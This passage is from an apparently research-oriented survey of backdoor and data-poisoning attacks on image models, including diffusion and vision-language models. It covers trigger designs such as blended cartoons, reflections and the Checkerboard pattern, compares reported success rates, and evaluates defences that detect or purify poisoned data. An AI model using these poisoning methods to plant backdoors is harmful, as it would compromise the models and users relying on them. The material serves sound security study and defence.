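In the attacks so far, unrelated images stay on the attacker's computer or in the fine-tuning of a stolen model. They can also go into the poisoned pictures themselves, an idea that is older than Narcissus. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a cartoon of Hello Kitty into photographs of faces:

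x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here x is the face, k is the cartoon, and α sets how strongly the cartoon shows. At α = 0.02, a pixel whose value differs by 200 between the two images changes by 4, too little to notice. At α = 0.2 it changes by 40, and the cartoon looks like a watermark.

Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model trained on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They added 115 faces blended with the cartoon at α = 0.02 and labelled them all as the target person, which made this a dirty-label attack. At test time they blended the cartoon in more strongly, an early case of test-time amplification. The model identified 83.00% of the test faces as the target at α = 0.2 and 37.26% at α = 0.1.

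The cartoon carries no information about the task. A picture of random noise worked as well or better, and was harder to see than the cartoon at the same strength. It reached a 97.43% attack success rate with 115 poisoned faces when blended at 0.2 for training and 0.5 for testing. A trigger of this kind only has to be distinctive and consistent, because training on the false labels links it to the target class. With correct labels and only 50 images, the same method had a success rate of 0.31% in the CIFAR-10 comparison of Ma and colleagues.

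Chen and colleagues drew the faces under the cartoon from the same collection of YouTube videos as the victim's training set, using a separate portion set aside for the attacker. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's actual pictures, but these related faces are excellent substitutes for them.

They also used pictures of glasses, which a person can wear in front of a camera, as triggers. In a very small test, five volunteers put on real sunglasses and sat for photographs from five angles. For each volunteer, the poisoned data included photographs of the other four plus digitally edited faces. With 40 poisoned images, every photograph of two volunteers fooled the model, but some photographs of the other three failed to fool it even with 200.

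### Reflections from other people's photographs

A photograph taken through a window often contains a faint reflection of something else, and few people who check training data would think it suspicious. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used such reflections as the trigger in a clean-label attack called Refool. The poisoned picture is

x′ = x + x_R ⊗ k

where x is a picture from the target class, x_R is an unrelated photograph and ⊗ k stands for an operation that makes it look like a reflection. Depending on k, the photograph becomes dimmer, goes out of focus or appears twice with a small shift, as it does in thick glass.

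The reflected photographs came from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday scenes. Some worked much better than others, so Liu and colleagues chose 200 from 5,000 candidates over several rounds. In each round they poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with the current 200, trained a model on it and counted how many signs from other classes the model assigned to the target class when each reflection was added. They kept the most effective photographs and gave those outside the current selection a middling score so that they might be chosen in a later round.

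Liu and colleagues chose their 200 photographs using GTSRB, then used the same ones to attack four other datasets. They poisoned 20% of the target class each time. The success rate was 91.67% on GTSRB, 85.70% and 91.70% on Belgian and Chinese traffic signs, 81.30% on PubFig faces, and 82.11% on a dozen ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell by about two points at most. An attacker can therefore do the demanding work of choosing the photographs on somebody else's dataset, even one about a different subject, and needs only target-class pictures from the victim's.

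The test pictures carried reflections from the same 200 photographs as the training pictures, so the results do not show whether the model learned to respond to reflections in general or only to those of the 200 photographs. If it responds to reflections in general, ordinary window reflections might set off the backdoor by accident.

Refool performed poorly in a later test. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports that its average success rate was 6.04% across six small datasets, with 20% of the target class poisoned. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, the rate was 10.28%, about what guessing would give. The researchers had tuned every attack to be invisible, which may have left the reflections too faint, and at 100 images per class they poisoned only 20 images.

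### Unrelated photographs as the background

The trigger can also be an ordinary patch, with an unrelated photograph as the background. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) use this approach in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, targets models that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, the training program takes two random crops from the same picture and adjusts a feature extractor, called an encoder, to give them similar features. It also adjusts the encoder to give crops from different pictures different features. Later, someone trains a simple classifier on those features with a smaller labelled dataset.

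The attacker cuts out an object of the target class, such as a dog, pastes it into an unrelated photograph and places the trigger elsewhere in the same picture. Sometimes one random crop will contain part of the dog and the other will contain the trigger. Training then pulls their features together, and a classifier built on the encoder will tend to call anything with the trigger a dog. How often this happens depends on the layout:

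p = (1/S) ∫₀^S p₁(s) · p₂(s) ds

For a crop of size s, p₁ is the probability that it falls inside the object, and p₂ is the probability that it contains the whole trigger and none of the object. S is the largest possible crop size. Zhang and colleagues derived the layout that maximizes p, and in experiments the attack worked best with layouts close to it.

The unrelated photographs give the dog a new background each time, so the dog is the only thing that regularly accompanies the trigger. An earlier attack, PoisonedEncoder, reused the attacker's few pictures of the target class whole, so the encoder could link the trigger to a recurring lawn or sofa instead. The attacker also needs far fewer pictures of dogs. Zhang and colleagues used three, whereas two of the earlier attacks they compared had 650.

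The backgrounds came from Places365, a collection of scenes, and the encoder learned from 100 ImageNet classes. With three pictures of the target class and 650 poisoned pictures, 0.5% of the total, the attack's success rate was between 72.1% and 96.2% on four later classification tasks. PoisonedEncoder, with the same three pictures, reached between 44.4% and 76.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The three pictures came from the test set of the later task, so they closely resembled what the classifier would see. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find such pictures online, but did not test this in the experiment.

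### Public generative models

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used image generators, such as diffusion models, as a different public resource. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture, often one that matches a text prompt. Anyone who downloads such a model can use what it learned from an enormous collection of pictures without gathering any.

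An image generator can make the pictures that carry the poison. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) steers the generator at each step toward pictures that still show the labelled class but are already close to being effective poison. It then applies an existing poisoning method and keeps the pictures with the lowest attack loss. This produced much stronger attacks than starting from randomly chosen clean images. The method resembles the search for hard images by Nguyen and colleagues, except that the attacker makes suitable pictures instead of finding them in a fixed collection. The guidance relies on a classifier already trained on the classes, so an attacker who knew only one class would need a substitute.

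*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar technique to vision-language models. The attacker might want a model to write "dog" where it should write "people". The poisoned picture keeps its true caption, but a diffusion model repaints part of it so that its features approach those of another picture that contains the trigger. *CBV* measures these features with CLIP, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. It repaints only the region that matters most to a classifier, because stray specks in a plain background are easy to see. The picture is meant to look natural however much its pixels change, so the usual perturbation budget is a poor measure of how visible the attack is. The success rate was over 80% across four models. The public models replace knowledge of the victim's model but not access to the training data, which the attacker already has because they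 compile and publish the whole dataset in this scenario.

Generated pictures can make poisoning harder. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* studies victims who enlarge a small dataset with pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public generator. Most older attacks became weaker when the attacker added ordinary triggers to the generated pictures. The average success rate of COMBAT, which trains a network to produce its trigger, fell from 22.70% to 7.86%. The researchers therefore inserted the trigger partway through generation, in the compressed form of the picture that Stable Diffusion works on, and reached an average of 71.74%. However, they computed this trigger with the victim's original data, so the attacker still needs that data even though the generator is public.

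An attacker can also corrupt the generator. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a diffusion model that adds a faint trigger whenever it draws the target class. A victim downloads the model, uses it to generate pictures of aeroplanes and golf balls, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier acquires a backdoor even though every label is correct and nobody has touched the victim's dataset. This combines the two routes described above, since the attacker tampers with one model to poison the data for another.

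When a diffusion model was trained from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack on the classifier succeeded between about 60% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the trigger. Lu and colleagues put the trigger on every target-class picture in the generator's training data, a far larger share than a contributor could usually poison. Altering an existing generator was harder, and ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion with a COMBAT trigger gave a success rate of only 2.5%. A generator already trained on so many clean pictures does not easily learn a faint new pattern, its compression blurs fine detail, and its denoising steps remove what remains of the trigger as noise. Lu and colleagues had to design a smoother trigger, the same on every picture, and add training penalties that stopped the generator from smoothing it away.

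## How well the results hold up, and whether unrelated data is needed

The attacks described so far all use outside pictures or models trained on them. In 2026 Yang and colleagues published a trigger that needs neither. Their Checkerboard attack makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker, and in their tests it did far better than Narcissus with the same number of poisoned images. If that result holds, an attacker has much less reason to collect unrelated pictures. In the same tests, Narcissus had a success rate of about 0.5% on CIFAR-10, whereas Zeng and colleagues had reported 97.36%, so the older result also needs checking.

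### A trigger derived from a formula

Yang and colleagues start from the idea that a model can easily learn a trigger if it changes images in a way that ordinary images rarely vary. They measure this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, a standard statistic for how well a single number separates two groups. Here the groups are clean images x and the same images with the trigger added, x + αδ, where δ is the pattern and α is its strength. A list of weights w reduces each image to one number, w · x. The ratio is the squared difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the sum of their variances. With the best possible weights, it equals

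S(δ) = (α²/2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, a table of how much each pixel value varies and how closely each pair of values varies together.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and, because neighbouring pixels usually look alike, a correlation of 0.9. If the trigger raises both by 1, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is about 1.05. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often both a little brighter than average, so the change hardly stands out. If the trigger instead raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 20, which is 19 times as large even though each pixel has changed by the same amount.

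An attacker without data does not know Σ. Yang and colleagues therefore replace Σ⁻¹ with a general assumption, that each pixel tends to resemble the ones directly above, below and beside it. They also make the trigger change a pixel's three colour values equally, so that it affects only brightness. The attacker then has to choose a value g_i between −1 and 1 for each pixel i that maximises

λ Σ_{(i,j)} (g_i − g_j)² + β Σ_i g_i²

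The first sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A pair contributes at most 4λ, when one pixel is at +1 and the other at −1, and a single pixel contributes at most β. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, because every neighbour of a light square is dark. Only the checkerboard and its reverse do this, whatever the values of λ and β. Vertical stripes one pixel wide would reach the pair limit for only half of the 1,984 adjacent pairs in a 32 by 32 image, since pixels in the same column match.

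This proves that the checkerboard is the best pattern by this measure, but a network may not learn the highest-ranked pattern best. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding eight different patterns, all with the same limit on pixel changes, to 20 CIFAR-10 images. The checkerboard had the highest ASR, at 95.72%, and random noise had the lowest, at 0.64%. The measure predicted the ASR of some other patterns poorly. For example, horizontal and vertical stripes get the same score, but their ASRs were 58.44% and 84.01%.

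Two of the patterns came from the actual covariance of all 50,000 training images. The one that could change colours freely reached only 10.23%, while the one limited to brightness reached 93.48%. The brightness limit is not part of the separability formula. Yang and colleagues add it because they expect brightness to be a more dependable cue across different networks. Computing the brightness-only pattern took the victim's entire training set, yet it did no better than a formula that uses no images.

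### Checkerboard's results on four datasets

The attacker needs no images to create the trigger, but still has to add it to pictures of the target class. Yang and colleagues picked these pictures at random from the whole class and compared the attack with others under the same limit on pixel changes. The figures below are averages over five runs, with the trigger no stronger at test time than in training. The last column gives the best result among six other attacks: Label-Consistent, SIG, COMBAT, Invisible Poison, GenBound and Hybrid.

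| Victim's data | Poisoned images (share of target class) | Budget | Checkerboard ASR | Narcissus ASR | Best of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 (0.4%) | 10/255 | 95.72% | 0.53% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 (10%) | 10/255 | 96.39% | 11.42% | 9.03% |
| CelebA, eight classes | 20 (0.04%) | 10/255 | 100.00% | 8.29% | 47.82% |
| ImageNet-100, a hundred ImageNet classes | 520 (40%) | 16/255 | 83.76% | 10.25% | 57.68% |

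Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. With a test trigger 50% stronger, Checkerboard succeeded at least 98% of the time on every dataset, while Narcissus never exceeded 26%. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave an attack success rate of 74.41%. Preparing the poisoned images took less than a tenth of a second, compared with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 seconds (more than a day) for attacks that train a surrogate or search for a pattern.

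The ImageNet-100 result is the least convincing of the four. Its pictures are the most like ordinary photographs, and the attacker had to poison 520 of the 1,300 images in the class. With 460, the ASR fell to 59.23%. Hardly anyone could poison that many except someone who supplies a whole class. On the same dataset, an attack called BAAT did better than Checkerboard, with an ASR of 93.40%. BAAT uses a pre-trained image editor to change visible attributes of the picture, with no limit on pixel changes, and its poisoned pictures differ much more from the originals.

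The perfect score on faces is less relevant to face recognition than it looks. The eight classes are combinations of three attributes (heavy makeup, a smile and a slightly open mouth), and each contains thousands of different people. Face recognition, where each person is a separate class, is the case that matters most for a single contributor. Narcissus succeeded on that task with three photographs, but Yang and colleagues do not report testing Checkerboard on it.

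### Why Narcissus scored 97% in one test and 1% in another

The two CIFAR-10 figures come from quite different experiments, and several other groups have since run Narcissus on the same dataset.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Budget in training | Strength at test time | Target class | Narcissus ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 48/255 | Bird | 97.36% |
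| Nguyen and colleagues | 25 | As published | As published | Not stated | 56.16% |
| Yang and colleagues, equal budgets | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | Aeroplane | 0.53% |
| Yang and colleagues, equal budgets | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | Aeroplane | 0.97% |
| Yang and colleagues, published settings | 500 | As published | Not stated | Aeroplane | 50.1% |

Yang and colleagues gave Narcissus a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, so the architecture does not explain the drop. The five missing images are unlikely to matter much either. The smaller training budget must have hurt, but it cannot account for the whole drop, because Zeng and colleagues still reported 30.6% with a budget of only 2/255. The remaining possible explanations are the test trigger and the target class. At test time, Zeng and colleagues made the trigger nearly five times as strong as Yang and colleagues did in their main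 comparison, and the weaker trigger could easily fail nearly every time.

This explanation is not enough, because Narcissus recovered only partly under its own settings. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisoned images and the original published settings for each attack. Narcissus reached 50.1%, about half of what Zeng and colleagues reported with a twentieth as many poisoned images. It is unclear from the appendix whether the test trigger was tripled. If it was not, the missing amplification might account for the shortfall; otherwise, the causes must lie in the target class or in details of the training.

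In the appendix, Checkerboard reached an ASR of 100%, but BAAT, GenBound, SIG, COMBAT and Hybrid all exceeded 90%. Its large lead in the main comparison is therefore limited to attacks with very few poisoned images and faint triggers, at budgets that its inventors chose. SIG also did surprisingly well, since its wave pattern needs no data, surrogate or search. It reached 92.5%, 42 points more than Narcissus. In this test, an attacker with 500 images to poison would have done better with SIG's trigger, which dates from 2019, than with Narcissus's, which was designed on unrelated images. The settings differ from attack to attack, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

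Sleeper Agent, like Narcissus, did worse when other researchers tested it. Souri and colleagues reported an ASR of 85% with 500 images, while the appendix gives 61.3% for the same number. Re-runs often change the original settings, sometimes without comment. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes its version of Narcissus as following the official configuration, but it gives the budget as 8/255, half the figure in the original paper, and doubles the test trigger instead of tripling it.

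Another independent test suggests that the target class explains much of the variation in results. To test a defence in *PureGen* (2024), Bhat, Jiang and colleagues built Narcissus triggers for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, poisoning 1% of the training set each time. Without the defence, the ASR averaged 43.95% across classes, and the highest was 93.59%. On CINIC-10, the average was 62.06% and the highest 90.79%. The perturbation budget was probably 8/255, half that of the original attack, but the attacker poisoned 20 times as many images.

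These tests suggest that 97.36% is close to the highest success rate Narcissus can reach on CIFAR-10. Another group got a similar rate for one class, so the result is not a fluke. But an attacker who cannot pick the class or strengthen the trigger at test time should expect a much lower one. This lowers the earlier estimate of 80% to 95% for an attacker with imperfect settings, which was based only on the experiments with birds.

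### Some targets are much easier than others

In the tests by Bhat and colleagues, ASR had a standard deviation of 33.6 percentage points across the ten classes. Given that spread, the average and the maximum, at least one class must have had an ASR below 24%. Zeng and colleagues fixed one target for each dataset, so their three headline figures cover a bird, a singer and a bullfrog, and the variation they report comes from repeating the attack on the same target. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, that success depends on the choice of target class.

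Checkerboard's ASR varies much less between classes. It ranged from 90.35% to 96.78% over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 94.56% for birds, and from 79.25% to 87.63% over ten classes of ImageNet-100. A likely reason is that the pattern is unrelated to any class, so it is about equally unlike all of them. A Narcissus trigger depends on what the surrogate has learned about one particular class, and it may have learned a lot about birds and little about ships.

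Average success rates hide similar differences in targeted data poisoning, a related attack in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image without adding a trigger to it. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes with gradient matching, which Sleeper Agent also uses. They tried to make the model misclassify each picture as each of the nine other classes, and repeated every attempt eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked every time for 58.67% of the picture-class pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

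The researchers could predict much of the variation in attack success between test pictures without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each test picture correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 aeroplanes the models recognised most consistently, and 93.83% of the time for the 50 they recognised least consistently. The same measure did not work reliably on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because the models had too few pictures per class to learn from.

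Xu, Zhang and colleagues left backdoors out of their study because they expect the difficulty of a backdoor to depend mainly on the trigger. The figures from Bhat and colleagues suggest that the target also matters a great deal, at least when the trigger is made to fit it. A backdoor's ASR is an average over many test pictures, so an ASR of 50% might mean that the trigger works on half the pictures in every class, or that it works on all the pictures of trucks and none of the pictures of ships. Yang and colleagues calculate the ASR separately for each class of test picture, but they publish only the mean.

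The variation in difficulty between targets matters more for some attackers than for others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluations should concentrate on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones is less powerful than it seems. But an attacker who is free to choose would pick an easy target, so a defender should worry about the attacker's best case. Someone who poisons photographs of their own face can't choose the target. For them, the variation is a real obstacle, and a success rate from one well-chosen class is a poor guide to their odds.

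### How unrelated were the unrelated pictures?

Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain frogs, although Zeng and colleagues report that the two datasets' classes are separate. The target class, bird, also overlaps, since Tiny ImageNet's albatross, goose and king penguin classes alone gave the surrogate 1,500 pictures of birds.

The extra birds hardly matter for the main result, because the attacker already has pictures of the target class and trains the surrogate on them anyway. The frogs are more of a problem. The surrogate learned from them to distinguish birds from frogs, which the victim's model also has to do, and a single contributor is not supposed to have that information. In practice, though, anyone who downloads a broad collection of everyday photographs will get some frogs, cars and dogs. The overlap weakens the experiment as evidence about unrelated data, but it does not make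 the attack any less realistic against a model for everyday objects.

The overlap is a bigger problem for the ablation that uses a surrogate trained on Tiny ImageNet alone. Zeng and colleagues present its ASR of 85.88% as a result achieved without training the surrogate on the target class, bird, but Tiny ImageNet contains many images of birds.

A fairer test would remove birds, frogs and every other CIFAR-10 class from Tiny ImageNet and run the attack again, and a stricter one would train the surrogate on something like textures or handwriting. Zeng and colleagues report neither test. Unrelated data helped much less in the experiments where the two sets of pictures did differ. Nguyen and colleagues saw only small gains when they used everyday photographs to choose which traffic signs to poison, and Ma and colleagues found that triggers made with Tiny ImageNet had no significant effect on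 traffic signs.

### What outside pictures still add

Outside images now look unnecessary for designing a trigger on the standard benchmarks. Checkerboard relies only on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which is common knowledge, so an attacker doesn't need to learn it from outside images. Part of what a Narcissus surrogate contributes may be this same fact, learned indirectly.

The outside pictures may still be useful. Yang and colleagues chose the images to poison at random, so they did not test whether ranking them with a public pre-trained network would reduce the number needed. The reduction could be considerable on ImageNet-100, where the attack needs to poison 40% of the class. BAAT's better results on that dataset suggest that models trained on other people's pictures can still help when the poisoned image is allowed to change visibly. A fixed pattern also has a drawback for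 the attacker, since a victim who has read the paper knows what to look for.

All the Checkerboard figures come from its inventors, as the 97.36% for Narcissus did. Checkerboard is a simple attack, so other groups are less likely to make mistakes when reproducing it, which is a reason to expect smaller discrepancies. Even so, the history of Narcissus is a good reason to wait for independent tests on other targets and with other training procedures before relying on the figures.

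### Larger models, larger datasets and heavier augmentation

Most of these experiments use small convolutional networks trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues also tested two transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 50.23% for CCT, a compact design, and 35.77% for ViT-Small, compared with 89% to 99% for four convolutional networks. With 100 poisoned images, the ASR rose to 76.06% for CCT and 53.58% for ViT-Small.

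The two transformers also did poorly on the ordinary task, with clean accuracies of about 88% and 84%, so their results don't show that transformers are safer. Yang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too small to train them properly. If they are right, a transformer with enough data might learn the trigger as readily as it learns everything else. Their experiment with pre-trained networks is consistent with this. They continued training three ImageNet networks, including the transformer Swin-T, on the poisoned ImageNet-100, and the ASR was between 79.21% and 84.51%. But those networks had already learned the same hundred classes from clean pictures, so the test does not cover the more usual case of adapting a downloaded model to a new task.

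The training sets are also small. The largest in either paper, CelebA, has 162,770 images, while collections scraped from the web can contain billions. Nobody can simply scale up the poison rates to sets of that size, because it is unclear whether success depends on the share of poisoned images or their number. Twenty images are 0.04% of CIFAR-10, and the same share of a billion would be 400,000. If success depends on the number, an attacker might still need only a few dozen. The existing results support neither rule. Twenty images were enough for complete success on CelebA, while 520 fell short of it on the smaller ImageNet-100. The kind of image and the number of classes evidently matter as well.

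The victims in these experiments also altered their training pictures only mildly. Large training runs often recolour pictures, erase parts of them or blend two together, in addition to cropping, flipping and rotating them. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report testing their main attack against such a procedure. Resizing may be a bigger obstacle. The poisoned pictures in the experiments are already the size the victim uses for training, but someone who posts a photograph online does not know what size a future dataset will use. Shrinking the picture could erase a pattern as fine as the checkerboard.

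## Finding poisoned images and repairing poisoned models

The victims in these experiments trained on whatever images they received, but a more careful victim can inspect the data first, change how the model trains, or try to repair the finished model. All three approaches rely on some difference between poisoned and clean images, or between backdoored and clean models. Researchers mostly identified these differences by studying older attacks, which stamped an arbitrary patch on hundreds or thousands of images. Many of the differences are missing with Narcissus, because it can work with 25 images and its trigger is already evidence for the poisoned images' correct label.

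### Filters for unfamiliar images

Filtering out-of-distribution pictures from the training set does not remove the poison in Narcissus, because the attacker uses the unrelated pictures only to train the surrogate and never sends them to the victim. The victim receives an ordinary photograph of a bird, labelled "bird", in which no pixel value has changed by more than 16/255. This picture would pass a filter that measures distance from the victim's classes, because it still resembles the other bird pictures.

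The trigger may even make the picture look more typical. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tried to pick 100 clean pictures from a CIFAR-10 class in which Narcissus had poisoned a tenth of the images. Random choice would get about 90 right. One method reconstructed a typical member of the class from a model trained on the contaminated data, then chose the 100 pictures closest to it. All 100 were poisoned. This fits the inward-pointing argument, although the reconstruction may simply have contained the trigger, since the model had learned it. Four other methods chose between 82 and 94 clean pictures, so overall they did no better than chance.

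Some attacks put outside content into the poisoned picture. CorruptEncoder, for example, pastes a dog into an unrelated scene. This gives a filter more evidence, but photographs of real dogs also have all kinds of backgrounds. A strict filter might also catch some of the hard pictures that an attacker selects with the methods of Nguyen and colleagues, but it would also discard unusual clean pictures, which a model needs to recognise unusual birds.

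### What inspectors and older detectors miss

People are no better at spotting poisoned images. For *META-SIFT*, 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies each checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. They caught about 90% of the poisoned images with wrong labels but missed more than 86% of those with correct labels, where someone guessing would miss about 90%. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images. The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, so inspectors might do better with larger ones.

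A program can detect some signs of poisoning that people overlook. Zeng and colleagues tested a frequency detector, which looks for fine-grained noise like that in the standard Narcissus trigger. It caught every image poisoned with that trigger, but little more than half of those poisoned with a smooth version. The attack with the smooth version used far more poisoned images, and the victim's clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points, so running the detector still makes the attack harder.

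Other detectors first train a model on the suspect data. Some then look for a separate cluster in the model's features, while others look for images with an unusually low loss. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of these detectors on CIFAR-10 with 25 images poisoned by the Narcissus attack. Six found none of them. The seventh, Beatrix, found three, and the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. Each detector found more than 90% of the poisoned images in at least one of the six other attacks tested.

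Confusion Training, one of the seven, fails because of how the Narcissus trigger is designed. The method adds clean pictures with random labels to the training data so that the model cannot learn what a bird, for example, looks like. The model can still easily learn an arbitrary patch, which reveals the poisoned images. But the Narcissus trigger resembles the features of the target class so closely that the random labels disrupt it too.

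The number of poisoned images also matters. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same detectors on 500 Narcissus images instead of 25. Without a defence, the ASR was 91.2%. Confusion Training lowered it to 9.9%, Activation Clustering to 4.3% and SPECTRE to 12.4%, while clean accuracy fell by four to five points. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that 500 images form a group large enough to detect. If so, adding more poisoned images to make the backdoor reliable also makes them easier to find.

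Yang and colleagues tested 19 defences against Checkerboard, an attack that needs even fewer poisoned images. Its trigger is just as faint but does not come from outside images. The detectors again did badly. PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed for clean-label backdoors, found one of the 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones. Two other detectors, Spectral Signatures and FLARE, found none. The model's features for the poisoned images largely overlapped with those for clean images of the same class.

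### Comparing the data with verified images

A defender can use images known to be clean as a reference. Pan and colleagues, whose group also invented Narcissus, built ASSET on this idea. It needs 1,000 clean images but not their labels. ASSET trains a detector network to have a low loss on the reference images and a high value of the same loss on the suspect dataset. These two goals roughly cancel out for clean images in the dataset, but the poisoned images resemble nothing in the reference set, so their loss ends up high.

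With 25 poisoned images among 50,000, however, the second goal would act almost entirely on clean images. ASSET therefore adds an inner step that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch and raises the loss only on those. On CIFAR-10 it found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images (92%) and wrongly removed about 170 clean ones (0.34%). The ASR fell from 99.7% to 9.68%, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.9%. At the original poison rate, this is the best published result against a trigger designed on unrelated images.

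ASSET did not work against Checkerboard. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it flagged 25% of the poisoned images and 38.5% of the clean ones, so flagging the same number of images at random would have caught more of the poisoned ones.

The reference images also have to be clean, which is hard to guarantee for data from the web. *META-SIFT* measured the effect of contamination using the simple BadNets attack. One poisoned image among 100 reference images cut the share of poisoned images that the frequency detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. For I-BAU, which repairs trained models, eight poisoned images among 1,000 raised the ASR after repair from 12.6% to 81.8%.

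Meta-Sift tries to extract a clean reference set from the contaminated data itself. It searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. The reasoning is that a model trained on clean images will do badly on manipulated ones. Zeng, Pan and colleagues report that the selected images were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks. The reasoning is more convincing for mislabelled images than for Narcissus, since its trigger is meant to make birds easier for a clean model to recognise.

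SAGE, published in 2026, takes a different approach and uses verified poison as well as verified clean images. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the defender has 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is too few to train a classifier, so Han and colleagues train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate public dataset, to give pictures with the same label similar features. The defender benefits from unrelated images here in much the same way as the attacker does. For each remaining training picture i, SAGE calculates

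ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

where j runs over the verified pictures, s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of pictures i and j, and g_j is 1 if picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. If ĝ_i is at least 0.5, the defender removes the picture.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures. With τ = 13, its score is 0.83 and the defender removes it. With τ = 3.5, the 20 clean pictures outweigh the two poisons, so its score is 0.22 and the defender keeps it. Han and colleagues give τ values close to both of these for what seems to be the same extractor, so it is unclear how similar to the verified poisons a picture must be for the defender to remove it.

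| Attack on CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images | ASR without defence | ASR with SAGE | Clean accuracy, without and with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% → 92.8% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% → 94.9% |
| Wicked Oddities, Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% → 94.7% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |

Only the first row involves a trigger designed on unrelated images, since the Wicked Oddities attacks of Nguyen and colleagues use outside data only to choose which pictures to poison. Against Narcissus, the three older detectors left a lower ASR than SAGE but reduced accuracy more. SAGE did much better than those three against the Wicked Oddities attacks. FLARE left an even lower ASR, between 7% and 10%, but discarded so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

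The figure of 22 pictures understates the work, because someone has to find the two poisoned ones. Even an expert who recognised every poisoned picture on sight would have to check about 200 randomly chosen images to find two of the 500 poisoned ones in this test. With only 25 in the dataset, the expert would have to check nearly 4,000. The method also relies on the verified poisons resembling the rest. Narcissus adds the same pattern to every picture, so SAGE should work well against it, but might not against an attack with more varied poisons. Han and colleagues discuss attackers who adapt in this way but did not test any.

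### Changing the training

Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, assumes that a model learns poisoned images faster than clean ones. After an early stage of training, it sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and later trains the model to unlearn them. The assumption is reasonable for a patch with a false label, which is usually the easiest thing in the dataset to learn. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned birds. The 500 images it set aside included three birds, none of them poisoned, and the final ASR was 98.47%.

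In a repeat of the test with 250 poisoned images, the method isolated three of them. Picking 500 images at random would have isolated two or three, so the loss was practically useless for identifying poisoned images. The defence also lowered clean accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5% on data with no poison, and to 75.3% with 250 poisoned images. Against Checkerboard, it left an ASR of 97.63% and lowered accuracy by about three points.

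A defender can also alter every training picture instead of looking for the poisoned ones. Since 2024, several groups have done this with generative models that redraw each picture, ideally keeping the bird and removing the faint pattern. *ECLIPSE* (2024) describes a diffusion model that needs very few clean pictures to train, but it is meant to counter poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors. PureGen, also from 2024, is the defence that Bhat and colleagues tested against Narcissus triggers for all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

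*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a faster version that rebuilds each picture from a limited stock of visual elements, which leaves little room for faint noise. The defence was nearly perfect in tests that included Narcissus with 1% of the training data poisoned. The diffusion version of PureGen held the success rate of every attack tested to 1.64% or less, with clean accuracy of about 91%. JPEG compression did almost as well, holding attack success to 1.78% or less. Since this much simpler tool can already destroy the standard trigger, the compute-heavy generative models are mainly useful for preserving accuracy.

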